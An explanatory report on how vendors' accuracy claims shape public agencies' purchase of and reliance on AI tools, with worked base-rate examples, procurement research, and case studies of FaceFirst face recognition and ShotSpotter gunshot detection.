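# How vendor capability claims drive overtrust in high-stakes public sector AI

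## What are capability claims and overtrust, and how is reliability measured?

Police forces, benefits agencies and other public bodies buy most of their artificial intelligence from private companies. This includes software that matches faces to photographs, listens for gunshots, ranks neighbourhoods by expected crime or marks benefit claims as suspicious. The buyers often lack the staff to test it, so much of what they know comes from the seller. A capability claim is a seller's statement about what a system can do or how well it does it. It may appear in an advertisement, a bid, a demonstration, a contract or a training course.

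The concern is that such claims by sellers lead agencies to buy a product and operators to rely on its output, and that this reliance harms people, perhaps through wrongful arrests or stopped payments. An operator is the official who acts on the output, such as a police officer, a dispatcher or a caseworker.

Each link from claim to purchase, reliance and harm needs its own evidence. Evidence about the claim consists of the seller's actual words and a test that bears on them. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from legal research. Companies advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Tender documents, emails and minutes can show whether the people who chose the product had seen the claim, and whether it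 outweighed the price, an expiring grant or pressure from above. Evidence of reliance comes from what operators did with the output, compared if possible with what they did without it. Evidence of harm requires a case file showing that the output changed the decision, since the agency might have stopped the payment anyway.

Even then the chain may not hold. Reynolds's warning about AI test results, that "warranted links don't automatically make a warranted chain", also applies here. Suppose a company overstates its product's accuracy to a city council, and two years later an officer using the product arrests the wrong man. If the officer never heard the claim and the department's rules weren't based on it, the claim did not work through the officer's trust. At most, it helped get the software adopted. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a comparison, such as one between operators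 who heard a claim and similar operators who did not.

In 2014 a BBC programme exposed organised cheating in English tests for foreign students in Britain, and the Home Office set out to cancel the cheats' visas. The testing company, ETS, then used voice recognition to find them, and classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, quote the National Audit Office's finding that the Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results and at that stage sought no expert opinion, yet began cancelling visas. Experts' later estimates of the method's error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Of 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won, though only a fraction of those did so by disproving the cheating. The Home Office's reliance on the results is well documented, but it is much less clear whether any assurance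 from ETS drove it, because the department already wanted to remove cheats before the results came in.

### Trust and reliance

Early research on trust in machines focused on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that the field still builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever the person believes about it.

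Trust influences whether people rely on a system, but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. A caseworker who doubts a fraud score may still follow it because office rules require it or because forty more files are waiting. A record of officials following bad output therefore does not, by itself, show that they trusted it.

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability, and they connect it with misuse of automation. In one of their examples of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Lee and See call trust that falls short of capability "distrust", while newer work such as *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) calls it "undertrust".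 Such distrust led operators in some paper mills to reject automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

A buyer cannot observe a system's true capability directly, so it has to judge the system by its demonstrated reliability, which is its performance in a test whose data, conditions and measure resemble the intended use. In practice, overtrust means trusting a system more than its demonstrated reliability warrants. Full confidence in an untested system is therefore overtrust, even if the system is excellent.

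Trust can also match a system's average reliability but be wrong in important cases. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes more capable systems from less capable ones, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An officer's trust has low specificity if they trust a face-matching tool as much with a blurred frame of night-time video as with a passport photograph. A single advertised accuracy figure for the whole product does not correct this.

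Vendors' claims can shape trust before the operator has seen the system run. According to Lee and See, initial trust comes from experience with similar things and from indirect sources such as reputation and gossip, then shifts as the person sees what the system does. That shift depends on feedback, so a caseworker who never learns which flagged claimants were honest has little to go on except the product's reputation.

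Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, but *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that these scores alone don't measure calibration, which depends on how the system performs in the conditions users meet. Other studies count how often people follow the system's advice. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are different ideas. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with lawyers, offers two more useful measures: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. For example, an official who approves everything accepts all the correct output but catches none of the errors.

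Automation bias is the tendency, despite other evidence, to follow automated advice or to miss problems the system doesn't flag. Researchers first studied it in aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet* cites a definition by Mosier and colleagues, who call wrongly following the advice a commission error and overlooking an unflagged problem an omission error.

### Accuracy, precision and the base rate

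A vendor's claim that a product is "95% accurate" can be true and still leave the buyer badly misinformed. For example, suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and its system catches 90% of the fraud but wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
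| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures come from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | fraudulent claims ÷ all claims | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% |
| Sensitivity | flagged fraudulent claims ÷ all fraudulent claims | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | flagged honest claims ÷ all honest claims | 495 ÷ 9,900 = 5% |
| Accuracy | (flagged fraudulent + unflagged honest claims) ÷ all claims | 9,495 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 95% |
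| Precision | flagged fraudulent claims ÷ all flagged claims | 90 ÷ 585 ≈ 15% |

The system is about 95% accurate, but about 85% of the people it flags are innocent. Software that flagged nobody would find no fraud and still be 99% accurate, because 99% of claims are honest.

The false positive rate is the easiest of these to misread. A manager who hears "5% false positives" may think that 5% of the flagged people are innocent. The share of flagged people who are innocent is called the false discovery rate. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) also explains this rate with an example about fraudulent claims, in which it is 85%.

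Precision depends on where an agency uses the system as well as on the system. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate. Bayes' rule, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to surveillance, then gives:

precision = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The same fraud detector's precision would rise to 67% in an office where 10% of claims are fraudulent, and fall below 2% where one claim in 1,000 is. In a trial on a file that was half known frauds, precision would be about 95%, without anyone falsifying anything. At the original 1% fraud rate, for half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the detector could flag no more than 90 of the 9,900 honest claimants, which would require cutting its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

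Low base rates also reduce the share of correct flags in real systems. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, where 17.3% of defendants counted as violent reoffenders, 47% of the tool's violent-risk flags were correct. At a base rate of 2%, which is closer to the share of defendants whom police rearrest for a violent felony before trial, the projected figure is 8%. The projection assumes that the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate stays at 4.3, but it might change in a new population. For iBorderCtrl, a European project to detect lying travellers, *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) uses a sensitivity of about 74% and a false positive rate of about 24%. If 5% of travellers lie, about 86% of those the system flags are telling the truth.

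A system with low precision can still be useful. A flag from the fraud detector raises the chance of fraud from 1% to 15%, which is a sensible reason to look at a file. Whether that is good enough depends on what follows the flag, because wrongly stopping a payment can do much more harm than making an unnecessary phone call.

### What different tests can show

Figures such as "90% sensitivity" come from tests, and some tests come much closer to the job than others.

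Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. Benchmarks are good for comparing products under identical conditions, but *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews a body of criticism that many do not measure what they are meant to measure. *Position* (2025) applies to AI a distinction from psychometrics, the science of mental testing: an evaluation is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures the right thing. An evaluation that consistently measures the wrong thing is therefore reliable but not valid.

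A vendor running an internal test chooses the data, the conditions and the measure. The test is useful because it may be the only one done on the finished product, but outsiders seldom see it. Raji and colleagues observe that companies rarely publish the results of internal audits and have no duty to do so. Without the details, a buyer cannot tell whether the test data resembled its own cases.

A field test examines the system in the setting where people will use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to compare laboratory and field results. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) uses "model testing" to confirm claimed capabilities and field testing to see how people engage with AI in regular use. In the pilot, NIST (2025) gave each application risk scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores worse. A travel planner scored 0.72 on fixed prompts and 2.36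 with human testers doing realistic tasks. A meal planner scored 6.30 on fixed prompts and 2.80 with human testers. Its fixed prompts were awkward, including requests for hamburgers for a coeliac and for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", which may explain the gap. These are example scores from a small pilot of consumer chatbots, but they show that a laboratory result can understate or overstate risk.

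In a field test, an agency that investigates only flagged claims can calculate the system's precision but not its sensitivity, because it never learns how much fraud went unflagged. To estimate sensitivity, someone also has to check a sample of the claims that the system passed.

An outcome study compares what happens to people with and without the system, using measures such as correct payments, solved crimes and wrongful arrests. Good output may not improve these outcomes, because staff may ignore it or already have the information. Reynolds distinguishes between benchmark responses, an application's output, the work after human review and the eventual consequences. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the next.

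The type of test a buyer needs depends on the wording of the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for matching claims to evidence. The first step in *Validating Claims About AI*, Stanford HAI's guide to that framework for policymakers, is to identify the exact claim. A benchmark can test whether a system "matches faces in a standard photo set," but testing whether it "helps detectives solve more cases" requires an outcome study, which even a high benchmark score can't replace.

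### How AI products fail

Raji and colleagues studied how AI systems fail. They started with more than 800 incidents in a repository that draws on journalists' reports, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself caused the harm. They sorted these failures into four groups.

Impossible tasks are those that no amount of engineering can make achievable. Some are impossible in concept, such as inferring criminality from a face, which researchers at Harrisburg University said they could do in 2020. Others are impossible in practice because the necessary data do not exist. Raji and colleagues say this is arguably true of many predictive policing tools, since crime records reflect who reports crime and where police look for it. A vendor might answer that forecasting recorded incidents is useful enough, but that is a narrower claim than forecasting crime.

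Engineering failures arise when developers design or build a system badly or leave out safeguards. Idaho's 2011 formula for setting disability assistance rested on data so poor that its developers had to discard two-thirds of the records. The state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered the state to disclose it. Staff who heard appeals said they lacked the authority and expertise to question its results.

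Post-deployment failures occur under conditions that a product's makers did not plan for, and the buyer may share the blame. For example, Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" images in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, which made false matches more likely.

A communication failure occurs when a company overstates what its product does or sells it for a purpose it cannot reliably serve. After criticism of its face-matching service Rekognition, Amazon said that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, but its own marketing had used 80% or 85%. Raji and colleagues argue that inflated expectations can create unearned trust and over-reliance, though their case reviews do not test that effect. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces their taxonomy and warns that misleading advertising could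 become a substantial source of risk.

The collection shows the many ways products fail, but not how often, because journalists report breakdowns and nobody has counted the products that worked. The taxonomy is still useful for reading a sales brochure, because a seller can be sincere about a system that could never do the job. Raji and colleagues also reject the idea that a product works if it meets the vendor's claims, since the vendor may have chosen a specification that does not solve the buyer's problem. For example, if no more than 5% of cases were fraudulent, software that flagged nobody would satisfy a contract for 95% accuracy in fraud detection.

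## Why do public agencies rely on what the seller tells them?

Several people handle the purchase before anyone signs, and they should reject a specification as weak as that one. But some never think to question it, some cannot judge the answer, and others get involved too late.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how public agencies in the United States come to rely on what sellers tell them. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven cities, most of them in information technology (IT) or innovation departments. They also read the purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates they could get from those cities. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves. The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts and their sample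 leaned towards large cities, so the study is better at showing how purchases go wrong than how often. They did not speak to vendors, so it gives only the buyers' side of any dispute.

### From need to renewal

A vendor's capability claims can shape a purchase before any competition begins. For *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges*, Autio, Cummings and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 state and federal officials. Eight named a poor fit between product and problem as one of the biggest difficulties, and blamed vague definitions of the problem. Instead of defining the problem, officials often listed the features they wanted, and often took the list from vendors' own descriptions. The seller whose brochure supplied the list then has an advantage. Operators know what their work lacks and could object at this point, but only if someone asks them.

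When the agency approaches the market, sales representatives give demonstrations, which Johnson and colleagues found had considerable influence on what city staff thought AI could do. Because the vendor picks the examples, a good demonstration shows that the product can work, but not how often it does. Some buyers have no expectations of their own. In 2010 a company asked the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department what accuracy it expected from face and iris recognition. The department replied that it had no expectations and wanted vendors "to enlighten us". The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law collected this reply for *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), its investigation of police face recognition.

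Buyers can look for information from sources other than the seller. The US government funds a technology information service for criminal justice agencies. But EurekaFacts, a research company that studied how these agencies choose products, noted that many officials may not know about the service or cannot navigate its material. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that advises governments on purchasing, tells buyers to always check references with other governments. A reference is less reliable if the agency giving it has agreed to promote the product, as some police departments did in their contracts with the predictive policing company PredPol.

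In a request for proposals, the agency sets out its requirements and vendors respond in writing. This is the agency's best chance to make a vendor's claims a condition of the purchase. In 2009 San Francisco's police required bidders for a face recognition system to achieve an error rate of 1% or lower, hand over their results from all earlier NIST tests, pass a verification test on delivery and submit to regular retests. Los Angeles County and Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation required no test or demonstration of face recognition accuracy. Yet both set specific accuracy rates for fingerprint matching, so they knew how to demand proof. Another agency, South Sound 911, asked for "a match rate of a 96% confidence rating". That wording confuses the score the software gives a match with the share of matches that are correct, so a vendor could satisfy it without showing how often its matches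 are correct.

A committee then scores the proposals. One procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues the record of a past IT purchase, in which ten employees rated each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The committee would then invite the top three vendors to give live demonstrations. IT staff may also review the product, usually for security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. They seldom ask whether it does its job, because they assume that the programmers of ordinary software have made sure it does. That assumption is reasonable for a payroll program but not for a product that has learned its rules from data. Even when an agency asks for performance figures, it may not know how to judge them. One city's privacy manager asked vendors for R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data,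 but her department didn't know what value would be good enough.

The contract determines what the city can enforce. The cities in the study had to sign one before they could use any system behind a vendor's paywall, so they could test the system on their own cases only after committing to it. After harms appeared, three interviewees regretted terms they had negotiated. Another city, struggling to reach its vendor, discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

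*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) classified 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It judged 77% to be standard boilerplate. Only 5.3%, or just under one provision per contract on average, dealt with transparency, such as audit rights and reporting duties. These counts don't measure how strong each provision is, but they suggest that many agencies have little written right to check a product after buying it. The advocacy group EPIC compiled a separate collection of more than 600 state contracts for *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), and their average term was seven years.

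When a contract comes up for renewal, the agency could judge the product on experience if somebody has recorded its performance. One city in the Johnson study used AI to detect gunshots. The vendor shared no evaluations of the system's performance and gave no guidance on how to assess it, so the staff devised their own measures. Seven of the 19 interviewees thought monitoring performance was the vendor's job, although a vendor has little reason to report unfavourable results. Officials told Autio and colleagues that agencies with a disappointing product are often reluctant to run a new tender and defer to the current vendor, which may wrongly tell them that only it can process the data it stores. Police Chief Magazine's *Technology, Trust, and Taxpayer Dollars* advises police to test a tool against their usual practice and track its results before they continue paying for it.

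### Routes around the checks

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without going through these steps, though they infer this from interviews and did not count purchases.

AI tools can most easily bypass procurement review when they cost very little, because cities let employees buy things below a set price at their own discretion, often with a government purchasing card. A procurement director explained that these thresholds use price as a proxy for risk, which doesn't work when a powerful tool costs almost nothing. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and in another an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. An IT director in a city with few controls said that his department often learned of small purchases only afterwards. The employee who wants the tool may therefore be the only person who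 evaluates the vendor's claims, and the city accepts the vendor's standard terms unchanged.

Vendors also offer products for free. Clearview AI, which sells face search software, offered police free trials, and Palantir donated predictive policing technology to New Orleans as a "philanthropic gift". When a product is free, an agency may not hold a tender, and its council may never vote on it.

When a grant pays for a system, the local buyer has less reason to ask whether the promised benefits justify the price. Crump (2016), in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, describes how Seattle's council approved a surveillance drone for the police without realising what it was approving. Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a centre that would link the city's surveillance systems. Crump argues that federal spending programmes can create confusion over who is responsible for such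 choices.

Agencies can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. More than four in five of the contracts in EPIC's collection went through NASPO ValuePoint, a cooperative programme run by the association of state procurement officials. One state holds the competition and agrees terms that others can adopt. This saves money and can strengthen the buyers' bargaining position, and the Open Contracting Partnership recommends it. However, later buyers then rely on what the first state asked the vendor. If it didn't ask for evidence of accuracy, dozens of other states may buy without any, and even if it did, the evidence may concern cases quite unlike theirs.

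Four of the nine agencies that sent contract records to Georgetown Law had bought or upgraded their face recognition systems without inviting bids from other vendors.

Finally, an agency may acquire AI without buying anything new. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide based on the same interviews as the Johnson study, warns that vendors may add AI features to products a city already owns without the city's knowledge. Six interviewees described how hard it was to turn off such features in software their city depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

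Cities can close most of these gaps if they decide whether to review a product based on what it does, regardless of its price. Since 2023, Tempe, Arizona, has required its departments to have IT staff review every AI acquisition. Another city added a checkbox to its purchasing software. Employees tick it if a purchase involves AI, and the request then goes to trained reviewers.

### Why the seller knows more

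Even a diligent reviewer depends on the vendor for most of the facts, including what data the product was built on, how the vendor tested it and where it failed. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors often cited intellectual property when refusing to answer questions in a request for proposals or to fill in the AI FactSheet, a questionnaire that a coalition of local governments wrote for vendors. Three interviewees had asked for accuracy figures by demographic group but did not get them.

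A vendor has a legitimate reason to keep its model and training data secret, because a rival could copy them. But it can usually state an error rate and describe the test that produced it without revealing either.

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 open-records requests in 23 states to learn what agencies could tell the public about the algorithms they used. The requests covered six predictive programs in fields such as policing, pretrial release and child welfare. In almost every case, Brauneis and Goodman received too little to judge whether the program was useful and fair. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its model and substantial detail about how its developers had built it. Companies claimed trade secrecy too broadly, but Brauneis and Goodman did not consider this the biggest obstacle.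 They also faulted agencies for not recording what they wanted an algorithm to achieve and how anyone had validated it, and for not insisting that contractors tell them enough. Officials may have questioned the vendor by phone, so missing records do not prove they were ignorant, but a successor deciding whether to renew the contract has nothing to check the product against.

Technical staff could make up for some of this, but agencies have few of them. A former employee of the General Services Administration, which buys for the US federal government, told Autio and colleagues that nine times out of ten, offices lack the data and tools to evaluate AI. Vendors test on their own private datasets, so a buyer who receives accuracy figures for two products cannot tell which is better. Vendors also often left out basic information unless a city requested it, so buyers who don't know what to ask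 may never receive it. One city bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give false answers, and accuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. The city assumed the product worked, so the vendor didn't need to make a false claim to sell it.

Asking the right questions helps only if the buyer can refuse a bad answer. One IT director turned a product down after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". She could do so because city policy required her approval. Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. Britain's local councils face a similar problem. Officials interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026) described a market with very few specialist suppliers, and one said that councils were "sort of at the mercy of vendors".

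### What FaceFirst advertised and what it signed

FaceFirst, a company that sells face recognition to police, advertised accuracy that it did not guarantee in a contract. On its website, it cited "an identification rate above 95%" in US government-sponsored tests and called its technology the industry's finest. But in a 2015 contract with the San Diego Association of Governments, which ran a face recognition system for local police, the company made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the product's face recognition. The contract therefore gave the agency no enforceable promise of the accuracy that the advertisement seemed to offer.

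The 95% figure also came from an old test, run in 2006 on an algorithm made by another company, Cognitec, whose technology FaceFirst used in its product. Georgetown Law's researchers call the claim misleading because it reduces accuracy to one number from one decade-old test. Cognitec's algorithm had doubtless changed since then, and the tests had become harder. San Diego's officers were using mobile devices in the field to search 1.4 million mug shots. Lighting, camera angle and database size all affect accuracy, so the advertised rate was weak evidence of how well the system would work for them.

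A vendor has good reason not to guarantee every match, since it does not control the photographs that officers take or the database they search, and software companies routinely limit their liability. But this does not explain why a vendor would refuse to guarantee any level of performance, because it could promise a result on an agreed test, as San Francisco had asked its bidders to do six years earlier.

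The advertisement and the disclaimer show that a buyer who had seen the advertised figure could not have enforced it under San Diego's contract. The two texts alone cannot show that the city's buyers had seen it, because Georgetown Law's researchers cite the website as it stood in 2016, after San Diego had signed. The disclaimer also does not prove that the product was inaccurate or that the advertisement persuaded anyone.

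### Other reasons to buy

Agencies also buy for reasons that have little to do with believing the seller. One is a shortage of staff, which makes any tool that promises to save time attractive. According to Government Technology, 51% of procurement professionals lack confidence in managing projects because of staff shortages. Another reason is competition. A military official told Autio and colleagues that "the risk of inaction is greater than the risk of action". Other officials said that some projects used AI because someone on the team wanted the latest technology. Kim and Kesari note that after a failure, agencies may turn to a more established vendor because it looks reliable, even at a higher price. A police chief under pressure after a series of shootings may need to announce something before anyone can know whether it works.

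Money and size matter too. The National Institute of Justice reported that 70% of large US police agencies used licence plate readers in 2014, compared with 20% of smaller ones. Larger budgets could explain that gap even if every agency had heard the same sales pitch. The research also found that US police agencies did not generally choose technology to fit their philosophy or priorities, although the link between these and technology choices was stronger in departments with at least 250 officers.

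Many buyers are sceptical. All the officials Autio and colleagues interviewed warned against relying too much on AI or believing it is always accurate, and some scrutinised proposals more closely when they came from colleagues who knew less about it. Some thought mistrust had deprived their agencies of useful tools, which would be undertrust. But most of them knew the technology well, and Google Cloud funded the study, so they may not be typical of public buyers. Vendors can also reduce reliance by being open. When one company disclosed the limits of its autonomous drones, the city that bought them wrote its policy to avoid using them in conditions where they were less accurate.

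To separate these motives from belief in a claim, a researcher would first check whether the agency chose the product or accepted the grant before it heard the accuracy figure. If it did, the figure cannot have caused the choice, though it may have helped to justify it to a council. Scoring sheets can show whether the figure earned the vendor points. The agency's later behavior is also evidence. An agency that bought because of the claim should reconsider when an independent test contradicts it, while one that bought because of a grant is more likely to leave when the money runs out. Neither sign is conclusive, since an agency may keep a discredited product because it cannot get out of the contract.

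Different people's beliefs may also matter at different stages. A council may approve a system because of its advertised accuracy, while the officers who use it care about something else. In San Diego, according to Biometric Update's *Alleged misuse of facial recognition software by San Diego police*, officers said they used face recognition because it identified suspects faster than fingerprinting. Speed is a separate motive, but a fast answer is useful only to someone who expects it to be right. Records of how often officers checked matches by other means would show more about their trust than the reason they gave.

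## Why do vendors and auditors report such different accuracy for the same product?

Buyers who get an accuracy figure still have to find out what the seller counted. The maker of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector, advertises it as 97% accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) found that police confirmed a shooting after only 13% of its alerts in June 2023. The gap comes mostly from alerts where officers find nothing. The company counts these as correct unless the police report an error, while the auditors counted only alerts that police confirmed.

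### How ShotSpotter produces an alert

SoundThinking, called ShotSpotter Inc. until April 2023, installs microphones across a neighbourhood. When they pick up a loud, sudden bang, software estimates where it came from using the times and angles at which the sound reached each sensor. The software discards sounds that are clearly not gunfire and sends the rest to a review centre. An employee there listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and either publishes an alert or dismisses the sound, ideally within 60 seconds of the bang. Most of the sounds never become alerts. Police then go to the location of the alert. In Chicago, dispatchers sent them to more than 50,000 alerts in 17 months.

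The accuracy of the product depends partly on quick human judgement. Under a confidential guide that AP described, reviewers were supposed to consider whether a sound had the cadence of gunfire and whether its waveform looked like "a sideways Christmas tree". The company replied that its data from millions of incidents proved human review made the alerts more accurate.

### What the 97% counts

The company commissioned Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) to check its figure. Across 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021, Edgeworth confirmed an accuracy rate of 97.69%. It also found that customers had reported no gunfire after 0.36% of alerts.

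Both numbers depend on complaints from police departments. A department that suspects a mistake reports it, and ShotSpotter reviews the incident and decides whether it made one. Possible errors include false alerts, missed shootings and locations more than 25 metres out. Officers who search a street and find nothing usually have no grounds for a complaint. Edgeworth worked from the number of alerts, the customers' error reports, ShotSpotter's rulings on them and some monthly summaries. These records could not show whether a gun had been fired when nobody complained, so an alert without a complaint counted as correct.

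ShotSpotter presents its reliance on police reports as a strength, saying its accuracy figure was "derived directly from police department reporting". The company also advertises a "false positive rate" of 0.5%. That figure is closer to a false discovery rate, the share of alerts that are wrong, but it counts only the errors that customers reported.

Edgeworth tested whether quiet customers had inflated the result, first by removing those who reported the fewest problems, then by assuming that they had complained more often and been right every time. Accuracy fell by less than 1% in both tests, so a few silent departments do not explain the high figure. But the tests cannot detect under-reporting that most customers share. If 10% of all alerts were false and departments everywhere reported only one false alert in 30, the recorded false-alert rate would be 0.33%, close to what Edgeworth found,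 and removing the quietest customers would hardly change it.

In its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), SoundThinking rejects the charge that Edgeworth's audit is unreliable. The audit does support the narrower claim that customers seldom report errors the company then accepts.

### What New York's 90% guarantee counts

Unlike FaceFirst, which disclaimed any accuracy for its face recognition, SoundThinking puts a number in its contracts and pays if it falls short. When New York's police renewed in 2021, the contract promised that ShotSpotter would detect 90% of outdoor gunfire from common ammunition and unsilenced guns, and locate it within 25 metres. This is a promise about sensitivity, the share of real gunfire that the system catches. The two sides measure it like this:

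performance = published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed shootings + false negatives)

Here a missed shooting is one that the sensors did not detect, and a false negative is one that the software or a reviewer dismissed. False alerts raise the company's score because they add to the published alerts. In January 2022 ShotSpotter published 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two, so its score was 102 ÷ 122, or 84%. If reviewers had also published 100 alerts for harmless bangs, the score would have been 202 ÷ 222, or 91%, and the company would have met its target.

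The formula is also a poor measure of sensitivity. It counts a missed shooting only after police confirm it, but counts every published alert as real gunfire. If one in five of Manhattan's 102 alerts had been real, the system would have caught about 20 shootings and missed another 20, for a sensitivity of about 50%.

The company owes the city two weeks' fees for any borough where it misses the target in at least two months of a quarter, and the city deducted credits for two quarters of 2022. Manhattan fell below 90% in 30 of the 41 months between August 2019 and December 2022. The company blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and moved or replaced sensors. All five boroughs were above 90% in the first half of 2023. In a statement about its audit, *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024), the New York City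 Comptroller's office argued that the target strongly encourages over-reporting. The auditors did not show that reviewers had responded to that incentive, but the contract gave the city no remedy if they did.

### How many alerts are correct?

The auditors took the police department's own records for June 2023 and counted what officers had found after each alert.

| Officers' finding | Alerts | Share |
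|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

Police confirm a shooting if they find evidence such as casings, a gun, video, a victim or a witness, or if someone has called 911 to report it. "Unconfirmed" means that they found too little evidence either way. It does not mean that the alert was false, so these records cannot give the system's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. They can set limits on it:

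confirmed ÷ all alerts ≤ precision ≤ (confirmed + unconfirmed) ÷ all alerts

Precision was between 13% (122 ÷ 940), if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95% (893 ÷ 940), if every one was real gunfire. These limits hold only if officers classified the other alerts correctly. They may not always have done so, since a 911 caller can also mistake a firework for a gun.

Even the upper limit is hard to reconcile with the company's figures. If 0.5% of alerts were false, about five of the 940 would be, but officers judged 47 to be unfounded. This suggests that many errors never lead to a complaint, even when officers recognise them, though one month in one city can't refute a national average.

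Over the eight months the auditors examined in 2022 and 2023, police confirmed 1,055 of 8,317 alerts. The monthly confirmation rate ranged from 8% to 20%. The comptroller, Brad Lander, described the problem as "chasing down car backfires and construction noise", but this went beyond the evidence, since some of the unconfirmed alerts were probably real gunfire.

The police could narrow the range by investigating a random sample of unconfirmed alerts more thoroughly, for example by returning in daylight to look for casings and collect private video. If 30% of the sample proved to be gunfire, the estimate for June 2023 would be about 38%. The department says detectives already follow up on most alerts, but it does not record whether they later confirm a shooting.

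Chicago's records give only a lower limit on ShotSpotter's accuracy. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. That is 9.1% of all alerts, the figure the inspector general published, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome.

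The same investigation found signs that officers relied on the alerts in a way that accuracy figures don't measure. A keyword search found 1,366 more reports of street stops that might be connected with ShotSpotter. In a sample of these, many officers had cited how often alerts occurred in the area rather than responding to a particular alert. The inspector general concluded that the system had changed how some officers saw and treated people there. Officers who treat frequent alerts as grounds for suspicion are also relying on the unconfirmed alerts.

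### SoundThinking's reply

In a letter to the comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) argued that the auditors had measured the wrong thing because gunfire often leaves nothing for officers to find. Revolvers do not eject casings, a gunman firing from a car may drive off with them, and other shooters pick them up because investigators can trace them. Victims flee and witnesses refuse to talk. Many alerts come at night, when officers cannot get footage from private cameras. The company also cited a police estimate that nobody reports 75% to 80% of the city's gunfire to 911, so the lack of a call does little to show that an alert was false. It attached recordings of alerts that police had left unconfirmed and said even an untrained listener could tell they were gunshots.

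SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* points out that the city's data were incomplete and that police were working through a pandemic and civil unrest. The company calculates that ShotSpotter alerted police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers did. It also argues that officers would stop relying on a system that kept sending them to places where they found nothing.

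These arguments are a good reason not to treat 13% or 9% as ShotSpotter's precision, but they do not establish the 97% figure. The company chose the recordings, so they show that some unconfirmed alerts were real but not how many. Its claim that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire assumes that the alert is correct, which is what a test would have to prove. Officers may also keep responding because dispatchers send them, and they cannot tell from a search that finds nothing whether the alert was wrong.

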